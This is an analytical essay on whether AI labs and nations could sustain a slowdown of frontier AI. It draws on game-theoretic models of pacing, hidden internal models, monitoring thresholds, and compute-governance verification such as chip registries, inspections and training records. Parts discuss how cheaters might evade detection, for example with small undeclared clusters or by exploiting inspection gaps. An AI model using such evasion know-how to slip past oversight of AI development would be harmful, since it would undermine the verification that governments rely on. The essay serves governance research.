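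In September, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* whether companies could slow down without an enforceable agreement. They describe two profit-maximising firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Unlike players in a one-shot game, each firm can respond to its rival's move, and the prospect of a response may be enough to keep both slow.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

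Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm is above it, both face the same hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may grow as that firm moves further above the threshold. It also continues during a pause, because the dangerous model still exists. Pacing means advancing at speed g, so that capability and safety rise together.

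Before any disaster, a firm earns

profit per unit of time = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α is larger than β. In the paper's worked case α is 2 and β is 1. One more unit of a firm's own capability multiplies its profit by about 7.4, and one more unit of its rival's capability divides it by about 2.7. If both advance by one unit, both earn 2.7 times as much.

Suppose the firms start level on the threshold, each earning 1 per unit of time, and discount future profits at a rate r. Their total discounted profits are then

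both pace forever: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

both race forever: 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)

Here λ (lambda) is the effective hazard. If the real hazard rises as the firms move away from safety, λ is the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the rising hazard does. With r at 3, g at 0.5 and λ at 0.9, pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm and racing is worth 0.345.

### Three ranges of risk

The outcome depends on where the effective hazard lies relative to two cutoffs:

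| Effective hazard | In the worked case | What is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not racing in every situation |

A firm that slows from 1 to g gains 1 − g fewer units of capability per unit of time. This lowers the growth rate of its profits by (1 − g)(α − β), the lower cutoff, if its rival slows too, and by (1 − g)α, the upper cutoff, if its rival keeps racing. The firm benefits from slowing down when doing so reduces the hazard by more than it reduces profit growth.

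The proof of the lower cutoff relies on what a firm can get without cooperation. A firm that races forever from the threshold is never behind, so it faces the same hazard as in a joint race. It also earns at least as much, because its rival cannot go faster. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself the joint-race payoff. At a hazard of 0.4, that payoff is 0.417, more than the 0.4 it would get from pacing, so no promise or threat could keep the firms pacing.

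The upper cutoff concerns a firm that is on the threshold and ahead of a rival that always races. The leader can pace until the rival catches up and then race again. Pacing removes all danger in the meantime, and above the upper cutoff that benefit outweighs losing the lead. A firm that is level with a racing rival can't remove the danger by pacing, because the rival's model would create it anyway.

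### The threat that sustains pacing

Between the cutoffs, slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival reciprocates. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of a leader on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and a follower with 0.10. The leader paces while the follower races, and the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both race from then on, the leader's payoff is 0.340, compared with 0.345 if it had raced from the start. If both pace instead, the paper's formula gives the leader 0.370. The leader therefore risks losing 0.005 for a possible gain of 0.025, so slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is at least a 17% chance that the follower will pace once it catches up.

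The firms can respond to cheating in two ways. In the first, whichever firm is behind races until it catches up, and a leader that is not too far above the threshold waits for it, so a cheater's lead is temporary. In the second, which game theorists call a grim trigger, both firms pace as long as both have always paced, but if either stops pacing, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat is credible if the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, because racing is then the best reply to a racing rival. The threat sustains pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing.

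A grim trigger would be dangerous in practice. The firms in the model see each other's exact capability, so they never raise a false alarm. A real company would have to judge from test scores and products whether its rival had cheated or had made an unexpected discovery, and one false alarm would end the cooperation permanently. Catching up is a more forgiving response, because the firms can return to pacing once they are level.

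### Hidden internal models

A company can see its rival's products but usually not the models the rival is still testing or keeping for its own use. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag, so that a new model becomes visible, earns money and creates risk only after a time L. A firm that stops pacing can race for that long before its rival notices. It is then (1 − g)L ahead, and it keeps this lead even if the rival races from then on.

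Let B(L) be what the cheater can expect. With a constant hazard, the paper's formula becomes

B(L) = (1 − e^(−mL))/m + e^(−mL)/(r − α + β + λ), where m = r − α + βg + λ

A company that cheats earns B(L), which is the profit from models it builds while its rival is still pacing plus the profit from models it builds after the rival starts to race. Cheating pays if B(L) is greater than the value of pacing.

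Fudenberg and Koh do not put numbers into this formula. Their worked case has a hazard that rises without limit, which their result on the longest lag doesn't cover, so the calculation here uses a constant hazard of 0.9 and keeps their other values. Then m is 2.4, and

B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718 e^(−2.4L)

This reaches 0.4, the value of pacing, when e^(−2.4L) is 0.232, so the longest lag that still sustains pacing is about 0.61 units of time. The same calculation for other hazards gives:

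| Constant hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm would rather stay on the threshold even if its rival could never detect its cheating. If the hazard is below 1, pacing depends on each firm detecting the other's cheating in time.

These lags can't be converted into months, because the discount rate and the growth in profits can imply very different lengths for one unit of time. A discount rate of 3 means that a profit one unit away is worth only 5% as much as a profit today. For a company that discounts the future at 20% a year, one unit would be 15 years and the longest lag about nine years. But a joint race multiplies profits by 2.7 in one unit. If that took a year, the longest lag would be about seven months. Profit is a safer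 measure of the limit. At the longest lag, 0.61, the cheater's lead raises its later profits by about 36% compared with a level race.

### The gap between internal and public models in 2026

Several reports from 2026 suggest the real gap is large. In March, a data leak revealed Mythos, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Fortune, 2026). In August, the company disclosed another unreleased model, "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic described the improvement as noticeable but smaller than the previous jump, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

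By November the gap had apparently widened. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. The sources are anonymous, and the article does not give the gap in months. But some of the evidence is public, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, that an Anthropic mathematician produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

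Delaying or withholding a model may protect the public from a dangerous system, but it also lengthens the time in which a rival cannot see how far the company has got. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, and Mills reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. If companies never released their best models and had no other way of seeing each other's progress, Fudenberg and Koh's model implies that they would keep to a slower pace only if the hazard were above the upper cutoff.

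Internal AI systems also matter more in reality than in the model, where they have no effect until release. Developers use them to build the next generation, which makes a hidden race more rewarding. But they can also do harm before release, which makes a hidden race riskier for the company running it. Mills attributes the hack of the AI company Hugging Face to unreleased systems, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". It is unclear which effect is stronger.

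One proposal would narrow the gap by law. Amodei suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a lab may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the lab to release the model to the public during that period. A company's internal models could then be only about one generation ahead of its public ones. The drawback is that a company with a model it considered unsafe would have to either release it or stop building on it. Outside evaluators could narrow the gap without a public release. Four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models in early 2026, although METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) notes that any of them could have withdrawn silently.

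### More than two companies

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have only two firms, but at least three American companies are at or near the frontier. With more firms, each has more rivals to watch, and one defector can set off a race among all of them.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models any number of labs. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Arriving earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but its work also adds to a danger that all the labs share. Gan starts from a scenario, not an estimate, in which three racing labs have a 75% chance of catastrophe, and then changes the number of labs:

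| Racing labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the run | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With three labs, a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would cut research to 0.06% of compute, lengthen the run to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab slowed that much, the other two would cut their research from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That reduction is only 27% as large as the one under the common rule.

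Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, which seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh. They differ mainly because each lab in Gan's model chooses one research share for the whole run, so it can't punish a rival for speeding up. That assumption is too pessimistic for companies that can observe each other and respond. But Fudenberg and Koh are probably too optimistic about what a leader can achieve alone, because in their model only the most capable firm creates danger. If every lab's work adds to the risk, as in Gan's model, a leader that slows down removes only part of that risk.

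### Safety progress, copying and disagreement

Fudenberg and Koh treat the speed of safety progress, g, as fixed, but their results are sensitive to it. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest tolerable lag is 0.25 when g is 0.4 and 0.61 when g is 0.5. When g is 0.6, pacing can be sustained with any lag. Companies might therefore make a slowdown easier to sustain by moving compute from capability research to safety while it lasts.

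However, more safety research can also speed up a race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would have fallen further if the labs had not sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger, so they give up less by pacing themselves. Safety research in Gan's model reduces the danger at every speed, which makes racing less risky for the labs too.

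The starting point also matters, because firms already above the threshold must wait for safety to catch up, with their profits standing still while the danger continues. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the paper's formulas imply that two evenly matched firms would wait only if safety would catch up within about 0.12 units of time, and would otherwise do better to race on. This is troubling if the employees who spoke to Mills are right that capability is already well ahead of control. The result depends on the assumption that firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

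Their firms learn nothing from each other's work. Diffusion would normally reduce the reward for cheating, but copying released products would not help here, because by the time the cheater starts releasing its faster models, the rival already has a more capable unreleased model of its own. At the other extreme, Gan considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some research private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

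Finally, the firms agree on how dangerous the technology is. If one put the hazard at 0.9 and the other at 0.4, the second would race, so pacing depends on the less worried company.

### Reaching the better equilibrium

Between the cutoffs, the firms are in an assurance game, so they won't necessarily choose pacing. Fudenberg and Koh's July paper, *Racing to Ruin*, shows how slow detection can keep firms racing. In its model, firms decide when to stop permanently, and only further development is dangerous. Even when each firm immediately sees the other stop, competition can lead both to develop much further. With the values from one of the paper's examples, two firms stop at 1.0 units of technology if their market shares are fixed, but may continue to about 3.5 if better technology wins customers from the rival.

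If a firm stops and its rival is slow to detect it, the rival keeps advancing and the danger continues. When detection is below a certain speed, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. Faster detection rules this out, but each firm would still prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Trust also matters, because a firm may suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh find that when trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

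At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring may delay a slowdown that companies would otherwise have started without waiting for proof. If a firm will soon learn whether its rival has stopped, it loses little by waiting, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping first becomes safe again only when detection is even faster.

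## How much monitoring a pause between two countries needs

Fudenberg and Koh's two companies can watch each other for free. Countries would have to pay inspectors and let them into data centres, so a pause between them needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, at a price both will accept. Gan works out when this is possible for a leading and a following country. The game has six steps:

1. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, m. This is the average number of findings a month that would expose a country that is cheating.
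2. The follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both countries race.
3. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27m in advance.
4. Each country chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret, without knowing the other's choice.
5. If only one country advances, the monitoring may produce a finding in time. Findings are public and always true.
6. After a timely finding, the country that paused either restarts its programme or keeps waiting.

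A breakout is a secret advance that the rival does not respond to in time. The table shows the payoffs when monitoring produces no timely finding, excluding the cost of monitoring.

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and that strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out by advancing while the other pauses. The risk of disaster is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that advances, so without monitoring the two face a prisoner's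 dilemma.

### Two limits on monitoring

A country that learns of cheating in time will restart, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. A timely finding therefore cuts the cheat's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. If p is the chance of such a finding, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. This is no better than the 2.5 from complying when

p ≥ 0.7/2.2, or about 32%

The amount of monitoring this takes depends on the response window, w, which is how long a secret advance can still be answered. With findings arriving at random, the chance of at least one in the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

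m ≥ 0.383/w

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, so m must be at least 0.032 findings a month. At that rate the average wait for a finding is 31 months, but the chance of one within 12 months is still high enough.

Monitoring also has an upper limit, because it reduces the agreement's value to each country. Each prefers the agreement to a race only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, so m can be at most 0.056. Some level of monitoring satisfies both limits only if the response window is at least 6.9 months. Mutual compliance is then an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, so the countries could still fail to cooperate.

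A 32% chance of detection deters a government that shares Gan's estimates of the payoffs, but a government that tries to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would take 0.19 findings a month and reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even with the most monitoring the countries would find worthwhile, an early breakout would succeed about half the time.

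Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses the same reasoning about deterrence but aims for a 95% chance of detection within two years. The paper concerns hidden training inside the United States, possibly by well-funded private groups. In its formula, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating is the gain from cheating divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. With the gain of 0.7 and the penalty of 1.5 from Gan's game, the needed chance is 32%. Deterrence alone would require 95% only if the gain were 19 times the penalty.

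Parshall advises inspectors to aim for a higher chance of detection when a potential cheat expects great benefits from a frontier model. If strategic control were worth 40 in Gan's game instead of 4, the necessary chance of detection would rise from 32% to 66%. A country that believes in a decisive strategic advantage is therefore much harder to deter.

Governments may also settle on a standard for political reasons. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

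### Why the response window shrinks

New chips keep arriving during a pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls even while both countries comply. With compute doubling every six months, the monitoring needed to deter it more than doubles in two years:

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Findings a month needed to deter it | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
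| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the value of cooperating falls to 1.0, the same as the value of racing. More monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but neither country would pay for it. A fixed detection standard also becomes inadequate, because finding a secret programme within ten months is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

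The date moves a good deal when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

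The planned pause lasts 36 months. A follower that starts cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so the game no longer applies after that point.

Equal safety research helps because it makes only the joint pause safer. In the main example, the follower gains safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. If the agreement commits the follower to match the leader, the simulated risk of disaster with a 36-month pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating then becomes less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring, so a response window of 5.4 months is enough. Equal safety research could be cheap to add if the inspectors who verify the pause can also check it.

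In the model, the growth of compute is a given, but an agreement could limit that as well. If both countries stopped adding chips, the response window would stop shrinking. But they would also have to give up the other uses of the new chips, such as serving customers.

### More equal rivals and a leader that cheats

A follower that is stronger at its own research catches up sooner, which also brings forward the end of cooperation. The first row is the main example, and every follower starts six months behind:

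| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time at the start | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 12.0 months | 18.9 |
| 27% | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42% | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 71% | 6.0 months | Never |
| 100% | 4.4 months | Never |

Parrack roughly estimated a Chinese lab's speed at 53% of the leader's. At that speed, cooperation would be supportable for less than two and a half months, if at all. Cheaper monitoring therefore matters most between close rivals. By Gan's equations, halving the cost of monitoring would make cooperation supportable until about month 11 if the follower moves at 71% of the leader's speed, and until about month 5 if it moves at 100%.

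The leader can cheat too, and the follower then has to respond before the leader's advantage becomes decisive. The main example assumes the follower has 12 months to respond at any point in the pause, but new chips also speed up a cheating leader. If the leader's secret progress becomes decisive once it equals the first 12 months of a full-speed run, the follower's time to respond shrinks and cooperation ends at month 12.4. If the leader must complete the whole 18-month run, cooperation still ends at month 18.9.

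When the two countries start with equal capability and compute, cooperation also lasts until month 12.4 if a 12-month advance is decisive, but it can never be sustained if six months is enough to be decisive.

How long cooperation lasts also depends on the share of strategic control each country expects in a race. If the leader expects 55% and the follower 45%, the follower gains less by cooperating and has more reason to cheat, so cooperation ends at month 10.8.

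### How much a pause reduces the risk of disaster

Gan simulates the risk of disaster separately. The simulation again starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which Lifland and colleagues gave only as an example. The simulated risk depends heavily on what happens after one country reaches the top of the capability scale.

| Policy | Risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Risk if both programmes run to completion |
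|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% | 99% |
| Leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

In the middle column, the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other's programme, for example by intervening against it. This comes close to assuming that the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. In the last column, the follower carries on after the leader finishes, with less safety knowledge. If it gained that knowledge as fast as the leader normally does, the risk after the leader's 12-month pause would fall from 94% to 62%.

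Even if the first arrival ends the danger, a 12-month joint pause leaves a 27% risk, only slightly less than when the leader pauses alone. A joint pause helps mainly because it can last longer. The follower overtakes a leader that pauses alone for more than 12 months, but a joint pause can last 36 months and reduce the risk to 2.3%. These figures assume that both countries comply throughout.

The simulated risks are also very different from the 10% and 40% in the game. When Gan puts the simulated risks into the game, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. The leader's threat to restart is therefore empty, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, the threat becomes credible, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. If the original 75% risk is lowered to 25%, the threat is credible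 immediately, but the countries have so little to gain from cooperating that the agreement fails after month 0.1.

Month 18.9 therefore illustrates how the game works and is not a forecast. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also a chosen input. The conclusion that the response window shrinks is more reliable because it depends only on a fixed capability gap and growing compute.

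### The security cost of inspections

Gan's figure for the cost of monitoring looks too high in money terms. At the start of the pause, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country 0.86, slightly more than the 0.8 it would spend on racing. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the cost of verifying the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement at perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. That estimate comes from supporters of the proposal, but even if it is several times too low, monitoring would still be cheap compared with a race.

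The information that inspections give a rival may be a bigger obstacle than their expense. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) hold that the cost of inspections is usually negligible compared with that of arming or war, and that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspectors must see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that their government would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected country can safely allow. Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting cheating is, because a country can open itself up until the other side would notice any violation at once.

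Gan leaves this security loss out, but a simple version fits into the game. Suppose each country loses 0.5 in secrets by admitting inspectors, however much monitoring they do. Each country can then devote only 1.0 to monitoring instead of 1.5, so the shortest workable response window rises from 6.9 to 10.3 months, and cooperation ends before month 6. A loss of more than 0.64 rules out cooperation from the start.

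Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods of arms competition that together account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries:

- In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes. The same office protected him personally, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Iraq obstructed the inspections even though it had suspended the programmes by 1996, and American officials took this as a sign that it had something to hide.
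- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They did not limit armies or air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would expose how few munitions it had.
- In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections itself. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

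Coe and Vaynman cite captured recordings in which Saddam's officials discussed the danger that inspections posed to the regime. The usual explanation for Iraq's behaviour is instead that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. The recordings are good evidence that the trade-off mattered in Iraq, but they cannot show how severe it would be for AI.

Daley places AI training somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is hard to hide, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military. An inspector who checks how a cluster is used could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its compute, where the bottlenecks are and how a leading lab organises its work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds model parameters, algorithms and user data to the secrets at risk. If the follower's inspectors learned the leader's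 methods, the follower would need less time to catch up, and the leader would need more monitoring to be safe.

Better technology may not remove the problem. Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that better tools for checking an agreement can also make espionage more effective. Daley applies this to AI, which could help analysts detect a forbidden training run but also help them draw military conclusions from routine compliance records, including records collected years earlier. A country that fears this will release less data, and its rival, now less certain, will ask for more access.

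A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether each side is complying. But both countries would have to trust it, and American intelligence reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead offers draft terms under which the United States and China would each run their own verification effort, and the joint technical body would not filter or withhold information from them. Neither government would have to rely on the other's word or an intermediary's, but each would have to accept that its rival might learn much more than whether it was complying.

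## Detecting and limiting hidden development through chips and inspectors

Most plans for verifying a pause start with compute, because frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Code and data are harder to track because they can cross a border in seconds. Compute governance means using control or knowledge of chips and data centres to monitor or limit AI development.

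Few companies can make advanced chips. Goldstein names Nvidia, AMD and Intel as the market leaders, while one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates manufacturing. A large training run also needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them close together. These sites need so much electricity and cooling that grid operators and satellites can usually detect them.

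### The size of a training run

Consider a run of 10^26 operations, the size above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, applies. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends much of its time waiting for data. If it does useful work at 40% of its top speed, and the run lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds), then

chips needed = 10^26 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000

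Each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. The site therefore needs about 40 megawatts, roughly what 33,000 American homes use.

Better algorithms reduce that number every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that continued, the same capability would take far fewer chips:

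| Years of progress in algorithms | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 10,200 | 14 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1,300 | 1.8 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 450 | 0.6 megawatts |

Epoch AI's range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, so the run could need anywhere from 1,000 to 8,800 chips after two years. Faster chips would lower the number further, but a developer that wanted to pass the 2026 frontier would probably need a larger run than this one.

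A fixed limit on the size of a run therefore becomes looser over time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* allows for this by setting its ceiling at 10^24 operations, which 290 chips could perform in 100 days. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the ceiling. The draft also restricts research on better algorithms. Without that restriction, even this ceiling would have to fall. But such research can need far fewer chips than a frontier run, so counting chips is a poor way to detect it.

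### A verification scheme, step by step

Yonadav Shavit set out the basic design in 2023 in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on, that developers keep records of each training run, and that governments track the chip supply so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's later proposal for the United States and China, builds on these ideas. Each country would declare its compute and open its data centres to audits. According to Gan's summary, inspectors would count the chips, and training would take place only in audited clusters. The two countries would agree in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040, which leaves several years to build the system before the pause.

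They would need that time, because much of it does not exist yet:

| Step | What it establishes | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Sellers keep records, but no international registry exists |
| Declared data centres | Where large training runs could take place | Satellites and power records can help find large sites, but no treaty requires declarations |
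| Inspection | Whether a site matches its declaration | Routine for nuclear materials, untried for AI under a treaty |
| Checks on chip activity | Whether the chips are training a forbidden model | Mostly research |
| Training records | How a developer produced a particular model | Developers keep records, but proving them complete and genuine is still research |
| Whistleblowers | What people inside a project know | Some legal protection exists, but no international channel |

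A registry would track each advanced chip from the factory to its owner and record every later sale. Few companies make these chips, so starting a registry for new ones would be fairly easy. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in.

Chips already in use are harder to register. Goldstein estimates that total computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, which is close to Gan's assumption that it doubles every six months. At that rate, a registry of new chips alone would cover 75% of the world's compute after one year and 94% after two. But the stock of old chips would not shrink, and better algorithms would let their owners do more with them. If a pause also froze chip production to keep the response window from shrinking, the registered chips would never exceed the old ones in total capacity,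 and inspectors would have to find the old chips some other way.

Next, each party would declare its data centres. The others could compare the list with satellite images, chip sales and electricity use. Parshall's proposal to monitor the power grid fits here, since a large undeclared load would justify a closer look. A 40-megawatt site is hard to overlook, but a 0.6-megawatt one could pass for an ordinary commercial building. If a country had bought more chips than it declared, inspectors would know that some were missing but not where to look.

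Inspectors would then visit the declared sites, count the chips and check their serial numbers. They would need to examine only a sample of the chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each chip keeps a reliable record of its work, as Shavit proposed, a random sample of about 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. If better algorithms have cut the run to 3,600 chips, the sample must grow to about 830. A sample of that size is still manageable, but the method works only if all million chips are on the inspectors' list.

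### What the chips are doing

Counting chips does not show how they are used, so a country could declare every chip and still use some for a forbidden run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent ways to check for this. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the necessary technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent.

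One kind of monitoring device would record some of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors would take a sample of this data, repeat the declared computation on machines that both sides trust, and check whether the results matched the sample. To protect trade secrets, the machines could stay inside a sealed facility and output only whether the results matched.

Less intrusive checks may be unable to distinguish training from ordinary use. When a developer trains a model on scored tasks, much of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts, which is the same kind of work as answering customers. Inspectors therefore need more than power readings to verify a pause that lets companies keep serving customers and doing safety research.

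Training records provide a further check. A developer would save its training data, its settings and regular copies of the model. An inspector could pick two neighbouring copies, repeat the training between them and compare the result with the second copy. Repeating 1% of the run takes about 1% of the original compute. But identical training steps can give slightly different results on different hardware, so researchers still need a reliable way to distinguish harmless differences from false records. The records also cover only the runs a developer declares, which is why Shavit wanted the chips to save snapshots. A snapshot that matched no record would expose an undeclared run.

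People inside a project can reveal what instruments miss. In Gan's main example, deterring cheating at the start of a pause required a detection rate of 0.032 a month. If 500 people knew about a secret programme and acted independently, that rate would be reached if each had about a 1 in 16,000 chance of coming forward in a given month. The real chance could be much lower in a state that imprisons informants, and the other government would still have to believe the report. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law, but it does not cover reports of a broken promise to slow down.

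Using several detection methods helps because a cheat has to evade all of them. Three independent methods that each had a 12% chance of exposing a secret run would together have about a 32% chance, the level needed for deterrence in Gan's example. But many methods are not independent. If inspectors do not know that a site exists, visits, monitoring devices and training records all fail, and only intelligence agencies or informants are likely to find the site.

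All this could take a long time to build. Favaro and Clark pointed out that the verification systems for earlier weapons treaties, and the trust behind them, took decades to develop. The 2025 verification study also calls for safeguards against abuse, since a body that could see and stop large computations anywhere would hold a great deal of power.

### Evaluators inside the companies

International inspections are still a proposal, but outside evaluators have already begun working inside American AI companies. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei considered this the key step for verifying any promise about the pace of development, and compared the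 evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Later that month, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary and creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

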